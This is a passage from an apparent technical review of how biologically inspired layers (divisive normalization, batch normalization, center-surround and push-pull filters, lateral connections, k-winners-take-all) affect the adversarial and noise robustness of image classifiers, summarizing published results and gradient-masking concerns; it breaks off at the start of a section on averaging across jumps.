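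A recent experiment on motion perception is consistent with this, although it did not test normalization. *FlyHack* (2026) attacked a model built from the wiring diagram of the fly's visual system and some ordinary convolutional networks, looking for the smallest perturbation that reversed the direction of motion in each model's output. The size of this perturbation was a roughly constant fraction of the contrast. For the smallest convolutional networks, the fraction was 0.14 at a contrast of 0.5 and 0.13 at 0.25. For the fly model, it was about twice as large. A pattern of similar amplitude moving the opposite way can cancel the original motion, so a fainter original can be canceled by a smaller perturbation.

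Normalization makes faint signals more dangerous when the pool is local. Suppose a disturbance is the only activity in its pool. With σ = 0 and all weights equal to 1, its output is 1, the highest the layer can give, however weak the disturbance is. With σ = 1, a disturbance of 0.1 gives only 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. σ therefore determines how much the layer amplifies the faint parts of an image. If σ is large compared with the pooled activity, the layer roughly divides every response by σ.

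### Biases, locations and training

Even a shared divisor can change the function once another layer follows. Let a unit in the next layer have weights v_i and a bias b, and let it respond when its total input is positive. After normalization by a shared divisor D, its condition is

Σ_i v_i y_i + bD > 0

When a unit's bias b is zero, the divisor does not affect its threshold. Otherwise, the threshold changes with the pool's activity. A unit with a negative bias needs stronger input to activate in patches where the pool is more active.

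In a convolutional network, the divisor also varies from place to place. Suppose the evidence in one patch favors class A by 2 and the divisor there is 10, while the evidence in a second patch favors class B by 1 and the divisor is 2. Without normalization, a layer that adds up the evidence predicts A by 2 to 1. With normalization, the evidence is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the prediction changes to B. The attacker's best target also changes, because a given change in evidence now counts five times as much in the second patch, if we ignore its effect on the divisor.

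Engineers also usually train the network after inserting the layer, so the weights adapt to it. Miller and colleagues (2022) found in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* that a network trained with divisive normalization learned first-layer filters with more power at short wavelengths, meaning finer patterns. Its early layers were less sparse than those of a network without the normalization, and its final layers were sparser. Training with the layer thus produces a different classifier, and we can't predict from the algebra whether it will be more robust.

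### Local response normalization and normalized patches

Local response normalization, the version in AlexNet, divides each unit's activation a_i by a pool of squared activations from neighboring feature channels at the same location:

b_i = a_i / (k + α Σ_j a_j²)^β

Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution*, trained networks with and without local response normalization and attacked them with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. On MNIST, normalization lowered accuracy at every budget they tried, including from 31.8% to 25.6% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every budget. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 15.0% with the layer and 14.3% without.

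Part of the reason may be that Ranjan and colleagues adopted AlexNet's constants (k = 2, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75, with a pool of five channels). All five activations would have to be around 60 before the sum contributed as much to the divisor as k does. With weaker activations, the layer divides by a nearly constant value, which can't move the decision boundary.

Ranjan and colleagues' own proposal, compact convolution, divides much more aggressively. Before applying a filter w, it scales each input patch x to a fixed length:

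y = α wᵀx / (‖x‖₂ + δ)

Their argument for it is that a perturbation η that changes each of n inputs slightly can shift wᵀx by an amount wᵀη that is proportional to n. The patch's length ‖x‖₂ grows only as √n, so after the division the shift grows as √n instead of n. But the clean signal wᵀx is divided by the same length, so the ratio of the shift to the signal doesn't change, as in the two-unit example with a shared divisor.

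The FGSM results looked excellent all the same. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 69.7%. Three other results in the paper suggest that much of this gain came from gradient masking:

- Accuracy barely depended on the budget, falling only from 73.7% at 2/255 to 66.2% at 16/255.
- FGSM examples made on the ordinary network and transferred to the normalized one reduced its accuracy to 41.3%, so a black-box attack beat the white-box one.
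- The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, succeeded on practically every image. The mean distance was 0.352 for the normalized network and 0.277 for the ordinary one. On MNIST the distances were 1.449 and 1.393.

The boundary therefore seems to have moved outward by at most about 25% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on MNIST, far less than the FGSM accuracies suggest. One likely cause of this gap is that the loss saturates. On MNIST, normalizing only the first layer raised FGSM accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 31.8% to 44.4%, while normalizing only the last layer raised it to 60.3%. The last layer feeds the cross-entropy loss, and a large α there would saturate the loss just as multiplying the outputs by 100 does.

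### Divisive normalization in a model of V1

Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, later added a divisive normalization layer to VOneNet, a network whose front end imitates V1 with a fixed bank of oriented filters. The layer sits in that front end, matching where neuroscientists had found divisive normalization in the brain. The modified network kept 99% of a standard network's accuracy on clean images and was 18% more accurate, in relative terms, on corrupted ones. Its responses to contrast and to surrounding stimuli also matched recordings from primate V1 better, though not in every respect.

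These tests used common corruptions, not attacks, and division is well suited to some corruptions. A scale-invariant layer's output stays the same when all the drives in a pool are multiplied by the same factor, as in a uniform loss of contrast, so its Jacobian satisfies J(y)y = 0. This invariance covers one direction per pool, and an attacker can choose any of the others.

Some of the 18% probably comes from the V1 filters. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, found that a V1 front end without the extra layer already raised a ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3%. They then built a front end that imitates the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex. One of its layers subtracts and divides by the local mean luminance, and another divides by local contrast. This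 front end gave a relative gain of a little over 12% by itself and about 18% when placed before the V1 stage. They again measured only corruptions, and they left for future work separating the effect of the two divisions from that of the fixed center-surround filters between them.

### A network with division, thresholds and a Hebbian cost

Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, did test division against strong attacks, as one of several changes. They took VGG-16, a standard convolutional network with batch normalization, and replaced its first six blocks. Each new block computes its output in three steps. It first measures how well the input x at a location matches each filter w_k, regardless of the filter's length:

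y_k = max(0, ⟨w_k, x⟩ / ‖w_k‖₂)

It then divides by a mixture of two averages. M(loc) is the mean activation of all N filters at that location, and M_max is the highest such mean anywhere in the image:

z_k(loc) = y_k(loc) / (s·M_max + (1 − s)·M(loc))

The M_max term limits amplification where M(loc) is small, as σ does, but it scales with the image, so the whole block is scale-invariant. Cekic and colleagues set s to 0.1, so even where M(loc) is close to zero, the divisor is at least a tenth of its maximum, and the gain is at most ten times the gain where M(loc) is largest.

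Finally, the block sets z_k(loc) to zero if it is below a threshold τ_k. The threshold is specific to the filter and the image, and in the experiments it kept 20% of the activations.

All the filters at one location share a divisor, so division leaves their ranking unchanged, as in the two-unit example. But the threshold compares a filter's responses at different locations, where the divisors differ. Suppose a filter responds with 2 at a location where the mean is 1, the highest mean in the image, and with 1 at a location where the mean is 0.2. The divisors are 1 and 0.28, so the normalized responses are 2 and about 3.6. If only one response can pass the threshold, the second now passes instead of the first. In this design, division therefore changes which parts of the image reach the later layers.

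Training adds a cost that encourages a few strong activations. At each location it ranks the activations from largest to smallest, y^(1) to y^(N), and computes

L_block = (1/K) Σ_{k≤K} y^(k) − λ · (1/(N − K)) Σ_{k>K} y^(k)

Training maximizes this quantity, averaged over locations and images, while minimizing the ordinary classification loss. The first part makes the K most active filters match the input more closely. This is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The second, anti-Hebbian part pushes the other filters away from the input. Cekic and colleagues set K to 10% of the filters and λ to 0.1.

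They trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs without any noisy or adversarial images. The table gives accuracy on clean images, on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and under AutoAttack with two budgets. The last three rows come from networks in which they changed one component.

| Network | Clean | Noise | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
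| Full design | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Batch normalization in place of division | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| No Hebbian cost | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| No thresholding | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The full design doubled robust accuracy under both norms and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. A minimum-norm attack also needed larger perturbations on average, under every norm Cekic and colleagues tried. Still, even at 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on about three quarters of the images that the network had classified correctly.

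The components' effects clearly aren't additive, so subtracting the third row from the second, which attributes 9.2 of the 21.5 points to division, doesn't isolate its contribution. Division did not protect the network in either partial design that included it. A network with division and thresholds but no Hebbian cost was slightly less robust than the standard one, and a network with division and the Hebbian cost but no thresholds was much less robust. All three partial designs improved accuracy under noise, which again shows that accuracy under noise is a poor predictor of robustness to attack.

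Cekic and colleagues ruled out gradient masking because gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones. This is good evidence, but the thresholding step may still have masked gradients. An activation that falls just below τ_k jumps to zero, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Removing this step also reduced robust accuracy the most. That drop could mean that sparse activations protected the network or that the jumps hampered the attack. AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square, is usually weaker than a working gradient attack, so it could miss a moderate amount of masking. BPDA with a smooth approximation of the threshold would be a more direct test.

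The companion paper *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* (2022) calls the CIFAR-10 results preliminary and names adversarial training of the same architecture as a natural next step.

### How much comes from removing batch normalization?

The new blocks also lack something that the standard ones have. Batch normalization standardizes each unit's summed input h over a batch of training images:

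ĥ = γ (h − μ) / √(v + c) + β

Here μ and v are the mean and variance over the batch, c is a small constant, and γ and β are learned. Batch normalization differs from divisive normalization because μ and v are usually fixed at test time to values saved from training, so the layer multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Both constants can be built into the weights of the preceding layer, so a network without batch normalization can represent the same function. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from the weights learned in training.

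In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained otherwise similar networks with and without batch normalization. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD from 27% to 10%. For an 8-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under the same attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. They also compared ready-made ImageNet networks, and the batch-normalized versions lost between 8.5 and 11 points of top-5 accuracy under PGD. They did not intend these tests as formal security evaluations, but comparing two networks under the same attack requires less evidence than claiming absolute robustness.

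Earlier FGSM tests by Ranjan and colleagues gave less consistent results. Batch normalization lowered accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 31.8% to 11.2% but raised it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 14.3% to 26.7%. FGSM takes only one step, so the CIFAR-10 gain may well reflect a less regular loss surface that an attack with more steps could handle.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, used PGD with many steps and included layer, group and instance normalization as alternatives to batch normalization. These three compute the mean and variance from a single image, at test time as well as in training, so they are much more similar to divisive normalization than batch normalization is. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

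| Normalization | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, PGD | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 34.0% | 92.2% | 29.2% |
| Batch | 93.7% | 28.6% | 95.6% | 9.2% |
| Layer | 92.5% | 28.9% | 90.4% | 7.2% |
| Group | 92.8% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 6.4% |
| Instance | 90.7% | 13.4% | 93.4% | 10.8% |

All four kinds lowered robust accuracy here and in every other combination of network and dataset that Benz and colleagues tried. This counts against the idea that dividing by an image's own statistics is enough to protect a network, although these layers also subtract the mean.

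Gradient masking probably doesn't explain why the networks without normalization were more robust. Benz and colleagues compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly shifted copy, and found that the two were more similar without batch normalization. That similarity should make PGD more effective, yet PGD was less effective against these networks.

Benz and colleagues attribute the difference to what the networks learn. Some image patterns reliably predict the class in ordinary data but reverse under a tiny perturbation, so a network that relies on them is accurate but fragile. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on a dataset in which only these non-robust features predicted the labels. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with batch normalization but never did better than chance without it.

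Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, blamed the saved statistics instead. Adversarial perturbations shift the mean and variance inside the network, so the values saved from training no longer match. When they computed the statistics from the batch of test images, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02 rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. This gain shows real robustness only if the attacker also computes gradients through the new statistics. Saved statistics can't be the full explanation either, since layer, group and instance normalization don't use any.

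Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the division itself can be a source of instability in deep networks. They studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. In their setting an input is a matrix with one row per image in the batch, and each layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W and divides every column by its own length. They chose orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and used no other nonlinearity. Even so, for a suitable choice of weights the Lipschitz constant of a network with m layers is at least

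C · e^{γm}

for some positive constants C and γ (a different γ from the one in batch normalization).

The proof uses two nearly identical inputs, one with linearly dependent columns and one whose columns are very slightly independent. A well-chosen rotation makes some columns short, and dividing a short column by its length magnifies any small difference in it. This compounds over many layers until the outputs are far apart. Soleymani and colleagues also showed that a simple classifier placed on top can have a large margin on one input and still make an error after an exponentially small perturbation.

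They constructed this worst case deliberately. With ordinary pairs of nearby inputs, the stretching hardly grew with depth. Their experiments on image classifiers used random noise rather than attacks. Noise that gave an image new singular directions did more harm than equally strong noise within its existing ones. The theorem shows that normalization can create fragile directions even when each layer looks harmless, but it doesn't establish that this effect causes adversarial examples in trained networks.

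Under adversarial training, the effect of batch normalization depends on the training data. Benz and colleagues found that it had no influence on robust accuracy when the network trained only on adversarial images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, had found that it does harm when the training data mix clean and adversarial images, which have different statistics. Using separate batch normalization layers for the two kinds of image solved the problem, as did group normalization. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the layers. With a ResNet50 on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 13.6% to 23.6%, and clean accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1%.

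Papers from 2025 still treat batch normalization layers as a weak point. Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, compared ways of optimizing these layers during adversarial training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing them made networks more robust but noticeably less accurate on the test set. It proposes keeping the layers and limiting γ, because a large γ can undo the benefit of limiting how far the convolutional layers stretch their input.

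The 9.2 points that separate division from batch normalization in Cekic and colleagues' network may mean that division helped or that batch normalization hurt. In Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, VGG networks of 8 to 13 layers were 10 to 17 points more accurate under ℓ∞ PGD without batch normalization. Their budget was 0.03 on images scaled to unit variance, probably close to 2/255 on the usual pixel scale, so the harm from batch normalization is large enough to explain the whole difference. However, the network without the Hebbian cost also had no batch normalization in its first six blocks, and it was no more robust than the standard one. Testing a network with neither kind of normalization in those blocks would distinguish the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

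## Does inhibition between neighboring units help against attacks as well as noise?

Subtraction is the oldest model of lateral inhibition, and it is easier to analyze than division. Engineers have built it into convolutional networks as center-surround filters, pairs of opposite filters, and lateral connections between the units of a layer. They have mostly tested these layers on random noise and other corruptions, and rarely with gradient attacks.

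### Center-surround filters

Many cells in the retina respond to light at the center of their receptive field, while light in the surrounding ring inhibits them. The usual model is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow blur minus a wider one. For a small version in one dimension, take a blur with weights (1, 2, 1)/4 and subtract a blur with weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16. Up to a constant factor, the result is

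z_i = x_i − ½ x_{i−2} − ½ x_{i+2}

The effect of a perturbation on z depends on its pattern:

| Perturbation of size ε at every pixel | Change in each output |
|---|---|
| Uniform (+ + + +) | 0 |
| Alternating (+ − + −) | 0 |
| Stripes two pixels wide (+ + − −) | 2ε or −2ε |
| Random noise with standard deviation ε | Standard deviation of 1.22ε |

The filter removes the coarsest and finest patterns completely but doubles the stripes in between. An attacker doesn't even have to work this out. The stage is linear, so we can write it as z = Ax for a fixed matrix A, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is

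∇_x L = Aᵀ ∇_z L

This filter is symmetric, so Aᵀ equals A except at the image borders, and the backward pass filters the gradient the same way the forward pass filters the image. The gradient contains only patterns that the filter lets through, so PGD builds its perturbation from those patterns. Nothing in this stage is flat or jagged enough to mask gradients.

A fixed linear filter followed by an ordinary convolution is equivalent to a single convolution with a larger kernel, so an ordinary network with large enough kernels can compute anything the filtered network can. The filter only rules out functions that depend on the patterns it blocks. This might help if the network would otherwise have relied on fragile patterns at the blocked frequencies, but testing this requires attacking the trained network.

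Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, added center-surround filters to the first stage of a ResNet50. They applied them to a quarter of the stage's 3 × 3 convolutions, before the rectifier, and let training set the widths of the two Gaussians. In a separate network they added tuned normalization, a form of division in which each feature channel has its own main source of inhibition:

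x′_c = x_c / (1 + Σ_k p_k x_k)

All the responses come from the same location. The weights p_k form a bell curve over the channels. The curve is centered on the channel halfway around the list from channel c, and training sets its width.

Neither change made much difference to accuracy under noise. On small ImageNet-style images with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, average accuracy was 20.7% for the plain network, 20.4% with center-surround filters and 20.5% with tuned normalization. The standard deviation between training runs was about one point. Across all 15 types of corruption, average accuracy was 27.8%, 27.7% and 28.3%, respectively.

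Pogoncheff and colleagues mainly wanted their networks' responses to resemble recordings from V1, and they didn't attack any of the networks, so their study provides no evidence about robust accuracy. They used adversarial examples with ε = 2/255 to train two networks that combined several components, but reported only clean accuracy (44.8% for both) and similarity to V1.

### Push-pull pairs

Simple cells in V1 also receive inhibition from the opposite of their preferred pattern. If a bright bar excites a cell, a dark bar in the same place inhibits it. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, imitated this in the first layer of a ResNet. Each unit has a learned "push" filter w and a "pull" filter derived from it:

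w_pull = −w + w_max + w_min

Here w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights in w. The layer rectifies both responses and subtracts one from the other:

z = r(w ∗ x) − α · r(w_pull ∗ x ∗ A) + b

The function r sets negative values to zero, α is the strength of inhibition, and A averages over a patch of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 locations.

Without the averaging, this is less exotic than it looks. If w_max and w_min are equal and opposite, the pull filter is simply −w. Writing u for the push filter's weighted sum, the output (without b) is

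r(u) − α r(−u) = u if u > 0, and αu if u < 0

This is a leaky rectifier, a standard pointwise nonlinearity, and with α = 1 it is the linear filter. The averaging brings in neighboring locations and changes the layer's response to different frequencies. Bennabhaktula and colleagues found that weak inhibition made the combined filters band-pass, like a difference of Gaussians, while strong inhibition made them low-pass.

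The corruption results fit this analysis. On CIFAR-10, push-pull layers lowered the error on high-frequency corruptions by 6–7% in relative terms and hardly changed the error on low-frequency ones, such as fog and changes in contrast. On ImageNet, they lowered a ResNet50's average error under corruption from 66.7% to 64.5%, and from 52.23% to 49.95% when combined with PRIME, a method of augmenting the training images. But little of the ImageNet gain came from noisy images, where the error fell by only 1–2% in relative terms, compared with 19% for pixelated images. A rival design that blurs the signal before each rectifier and uses no inhibition did better overall.

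When the networks learned α during training, most values ended up near zero, so the networks used little inhibition. Fixing α at values from 0.5 to 6 made them more resistant to corruption, but on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it raised the clean error from 20.7% to about 25%. Bennabhaktula and colleagues ran no attacks and placed adversarial robustness outside the scope of their study. An attacker could respond to a band-pass layer by using the frequencies it still passes, as in the stripe example.

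### Lateral connections between units

Hu and Mihalas (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*, let units in the same layer influence one another directly. They first trained a small network with two convolutional layers in the ordinary way and froze its weights. They then gave each unit connections to its surroundings, covering 7 × 7 locations in the first layer and 3 × 3 in the second. For a unit with feedforward response f_j, the new response is

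f′_j = f_j (1 + α Σ_k W_jk f_k)

The weights come from how often two units are active together over the training images:

W_jk = ⟨f_j f_k⟩ / (⟨f_j⟩⟨f_k⟩) − 1

The angle brackets denote averages. The weight is zero if two units are statistically independent, −1 if they are never active together, and +1 if the product of their activities is on average twice what it would be if they were independent. Units with similar filters therefore tend to excite each other, and units with different filters tend to inhibit each other. Overall, excitation and inhibition roughly balance.

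When half of the pixels in MNIST images were replaced by black or white ones, these connections raised accuracy from 46.9% to 63.3%, but they lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 97.1%. With weight decay and dropout, two standard training methods, accuracy on the noisy images was 72.7% without the connections and 78.9% with them. On CIFAR-10, the connections raised accuracy under noise by only one or two points, and they gave no further gain when added to weight decay and dropout.

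The strongest test Hu and Mihalas ran was added noise, which they described as a "random, non-targeted adversarial attack". They left adversarial images to future work.

Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues (2019), in *KerCNNs*, did run a gradient attack. Their lateral connections depend on the filters themselves. For every pair of filters in a layer, and every offset between them, they computed the inner product, passed it through a sigmoid and normalized the result to get a kernel K. The layer's activity h then spreads through K in repeated steps:

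h_t = ½ (K ∗ h_{t−1} + h_{t−1})

K needs no extra trainable parameters. A sigmoid is always positive, so every connection in K is excitatory, and activity in one unit increases activity in others with similar filters. In a sparse code, units with overlapping atoms inhibit each other instead. The KerCNN results are therefore evidence about lateral connections in general rather than about inhibition.

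Montobbio and colleagues compared small two-layer networks with and without these connections under FGSM. The connections hardly changed clean accuracy.

| Dataset | ε | Without lateral kernels | Best with lateral kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 74.5% | 86.9% |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 38.1% | 69.2% |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 14.8% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 10.8% | 25.6% |
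| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 2.9% | 13.5% |

These gains are large, but they come from a single-step attack, and an iterative one would probably find more adversarial examples. The last column also shows the best number of spreading steps for each budget, which a defender could not know in advance. But Montobbio and colleagues say that one or two spreading steps in each layer beat the plain network in practically all their tests.

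The paper also doesn't state which network's gradients were used to attack the KerCNNs. Its example images come from FGSM on the plain network. If the KerCNNs were tested on those images, this was a transfer attack, which is usually weaker. If the attack used the KerCNNs' own gradients, the steady fall in accuracy as the budget grows is mildly reassuring, since a larger budget barely affected the heavily masked compact convolution networks. PGD with the KerCNNs' own gradients would be a much better test, and the spreading step doesn't prevent it, because that step is a linear operation on the activity.

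The study also included networks with learned lateral kernels, whose weights could be positive or negative. In most tests on corrupted images, these networks were no more accurate than the plain one. They beat the KerCNNs only under FGSM at budgets above 0.2, with lateral connections in the first layer alone.

### ConwayNet

The newest design takes its inhibition from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbors are alive. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, published in November, turned a rule of this kind into a layer with no trainable parameters. Let m be the average input to a unit's eight neighbors and z the unit's own activation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shallow convolutional network, the output is

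y = (1 − z) · B(m) + z · S(m)

B, the "birth" gate, is a smooth bump that peaks when m is 5/8. S, the "survival" gate, peaks at 3/8. On a black background m is 0 and both gates are nearly closed, at about 0.01 or less, so the unit's output stays near zero whatever its activation. At m = 3/8, B is about 0.06 and S is about 0.52, so the output grows with the activation. At m = 5/8 the two values swap, and a stronger activation lowers the output. An isolated bright speck raises m by only 1/8 for each of its neighbors, which opens the survival gate to only about 0.06, so the rule suppresses scattered noise on a dark background.

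In shallow convolutional networks it raised average accuracy under noise by 14.7 to 33.1 points, depending on the dataset. In a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the rule acts on learned features instead of the image, the gain was 6.3 points. Cohen and Gilmore also replaced the rule with simpler operations in the shallow MNIST network:

| Layer | Clean | Under noise |
|---|---|---|
| No lateral interaction | 98.9% | 76.4% |
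| Game of Life rule | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Blur of the layer's input, mixed into its output | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| Center-surround filter | 99.1% | 86.7% |

A plain blur gives nearly all the gain, so most of the resistance to noise seems to come from local averaging rather than from inhibition or the particular rule.

Cohen and Gilmore did not run a gradient attack. In their closest test, they pasted a bright square at a random position in MNIST images. A 10 × 10 pixel square changed 17.0% of the correct predictions with the rule and 21.3% without it. They did not optimize the square's position or contents, so the test measures resistance to clutter rather than to attacks.

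Anyone who attacks the shallow network will need to adjust its gradients first. Its first layer rescales the image using the median and the largest deviation from it, and the code treats both as constants on the backward pass, so the resulting gradient is not the true derivative. In one check of the gates alone, the true slope in a random direction was −2.86 and the code's was −1.49. In the direction that changes the image's contrast, the true slope was 0 and the code's was −9.0. This doesn't affect training, because the statistics don't depend on the weights, but PGD would follow the wrong slope. The attacker can fix this by letting the gradient flow through the statistics, as Cohen and Gilmore did for their check. Tied pixel values still leave the median without a well-defined derivative at many images, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful comparison.

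The rescaling also makes faint images vulnerable to tiny perturbations, much as scale-invariant division does. The network still classified 80% of digits correctly after their contrast was cut to 0.00001, far too faint for anyone to see. At that contrast, an equally invisible perturbation can turn one digit into another.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Averaging shows why tests with noise and tests with attacks can give different results. Suppose one unit reads a single pixel and another reads the mean of a 3 × 3 patch around it. If the patch is uniform, both units give the same output on the clean image. Independent noise in the nine pixels partly cancels, so the averaging unit's noise has a third of the single-pixel unit's standard deviation. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise all nine pixels by ε, which shifts both units by ε. Averaging does help under an ℓ2 budget,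 because shifting the mean by a given amount takes a perturbation with three times the ℓ2 norm needed to shift one pixel by that amount.

The gap between the effects of noise and of an attack grows with the number of pixels. For a linear classifier on MNIST's 784 pixels whose weights all have the same size a, noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts the output by √784 · aσ, or 28aσ, while an ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts it by 784aε. If the margin is 16.8a, twice the typical shift at σ = 0.3, noise at that level causes an error only about 2% of the time, but an attacker needs an ε of only 16.8/784, or about 0.021.

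For a linear classifier, noise accuracy determines the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, since both depend on the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so their noise accuracy may not determine this distance. Noise with σ = 0.3 moves an MNIST image by about 8.4, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled Ranjan and colleagues' MNIST networks at an average distance of about 1.4. The attack searches close to the image for the worst direction, instead of sampling typical directions far from it as a noise test does.

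ConwayNet's own results show how a network can gain under noise while becoming more sensitive in places that an attacker would choose. Cohen and Gilmore replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random values:

| Pixels replaced | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 96.3% | 67.0% |
| Digit | 60.5% | 74.4% |

The rule helps on average against ordinary noise because that noise falls on the whole image, and most of an MNIST image is background. An attacker can concentrate on the digit, where random changes do more damage with the rule than without it.

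## Does letting only the strongest units respond protect a network?

Subtraction and division weaken a unit's response by degrees, while a winner-take-all layer silences all but its strongest units. A perturbation can then reach the output through fewer units, but an attacker may be able to change which units win, and this can change the output abruptly.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the rectifiers of ordinary networks with a function that lets k units through. For a layer with drives y₁ to y_N, the output of unit j is

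φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is one of the k largest drives, and 0 otherwise

They set k to a fixed fraction γ of the layer, usually 0.1 or 0.2. In a convolutional layer, all channels and positions compete together. With 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions and γ = 0.1, 6,553 of the 65,536 units stay active. (Some sparse coding front ends make a similar selection among their coefficients.)

This example has five units with k = 2, and the next layer adds up their outputs using the weights shown. A positive total means class A and a negative total means class B.

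| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Total with k = 2 | Total with rectifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Drive before | 4.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10.03 | 5.53 |
| Drive after | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −2.03 | 5.47 |

Changing two of the drives by 0.01 each has moved the total by 12.06 and changed the class. With rectifiers, the same change moves the total by 0.06. The gradient before the change predicts a drop of only 0.03, because unit 2 has a derivative of 3 and unit 3, which is silent, has a derivative of 0.

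When two units swap places, their drives are almost equal, so the jump is about that drive times the difference between their weights, here 2 × 6 = 12. Lowering k raises the cut-off, so the units that swap have larger drives and the jumps get larger.

Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because they thought it might be too hard to get rid of adversarial examples, and proposed making them "evasive rather than eliminated". A k-winners-take-all network is a linear function of its input as long as the winners in every layer stay the same. When a winner changes, the network switches to another linear function and its output jumps. If the regions between jumps are small enough, any useful step takes the attacker into a different region, where the old gradient no longer applies.

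They proved that the borders are dense in a wide layer with random weights. Let m be the number of inputs, and consider another input whose distance from x, measured perpendicular to x, is at least √β times the length of x. Its set of winners differs from that of x with a probability of at least 1 − 2^−m, provided that the layer's width is at least of the order of

(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

The distance has to be perpendicular because multiplying all the inputs by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. If we ignore the logarithm, a layer must be four times as wide for the guarantee to hold at half the distance. The theorem applies to a layer at the start of training, and trained weights may behave differently.

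In a sufficiently wide layer, the jumps should do little to disrupt training. Xiao and colleagues showed that different training images activate almost separate sets of units in such a layer. A small change to the weights therefore affects the winners for only a few images, and the loss summed over many images stays nearly smooth. They also expected BPDA to fail, because an attacker would need a smooth approximation of every layer and the errors would accumulate.

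ResNet-18 networks were tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with several white-box attacks and one transfer attack. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across all the attacks.

| Training | Activation | Clean | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rectifier | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | Rectifier | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

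The network also passed one of the usual tests for gradient masking, since the transfer attacks were less effective than the white-box ones. But this is limited evidence because transfer attacks are often weak. Xiao and colleagues did not try an attack that searches by querying the defended network, and their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps.

### Averaging across the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps on the released networks. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. To see why, they plotted the margin as they moved away from a clean image in a random direction. It repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

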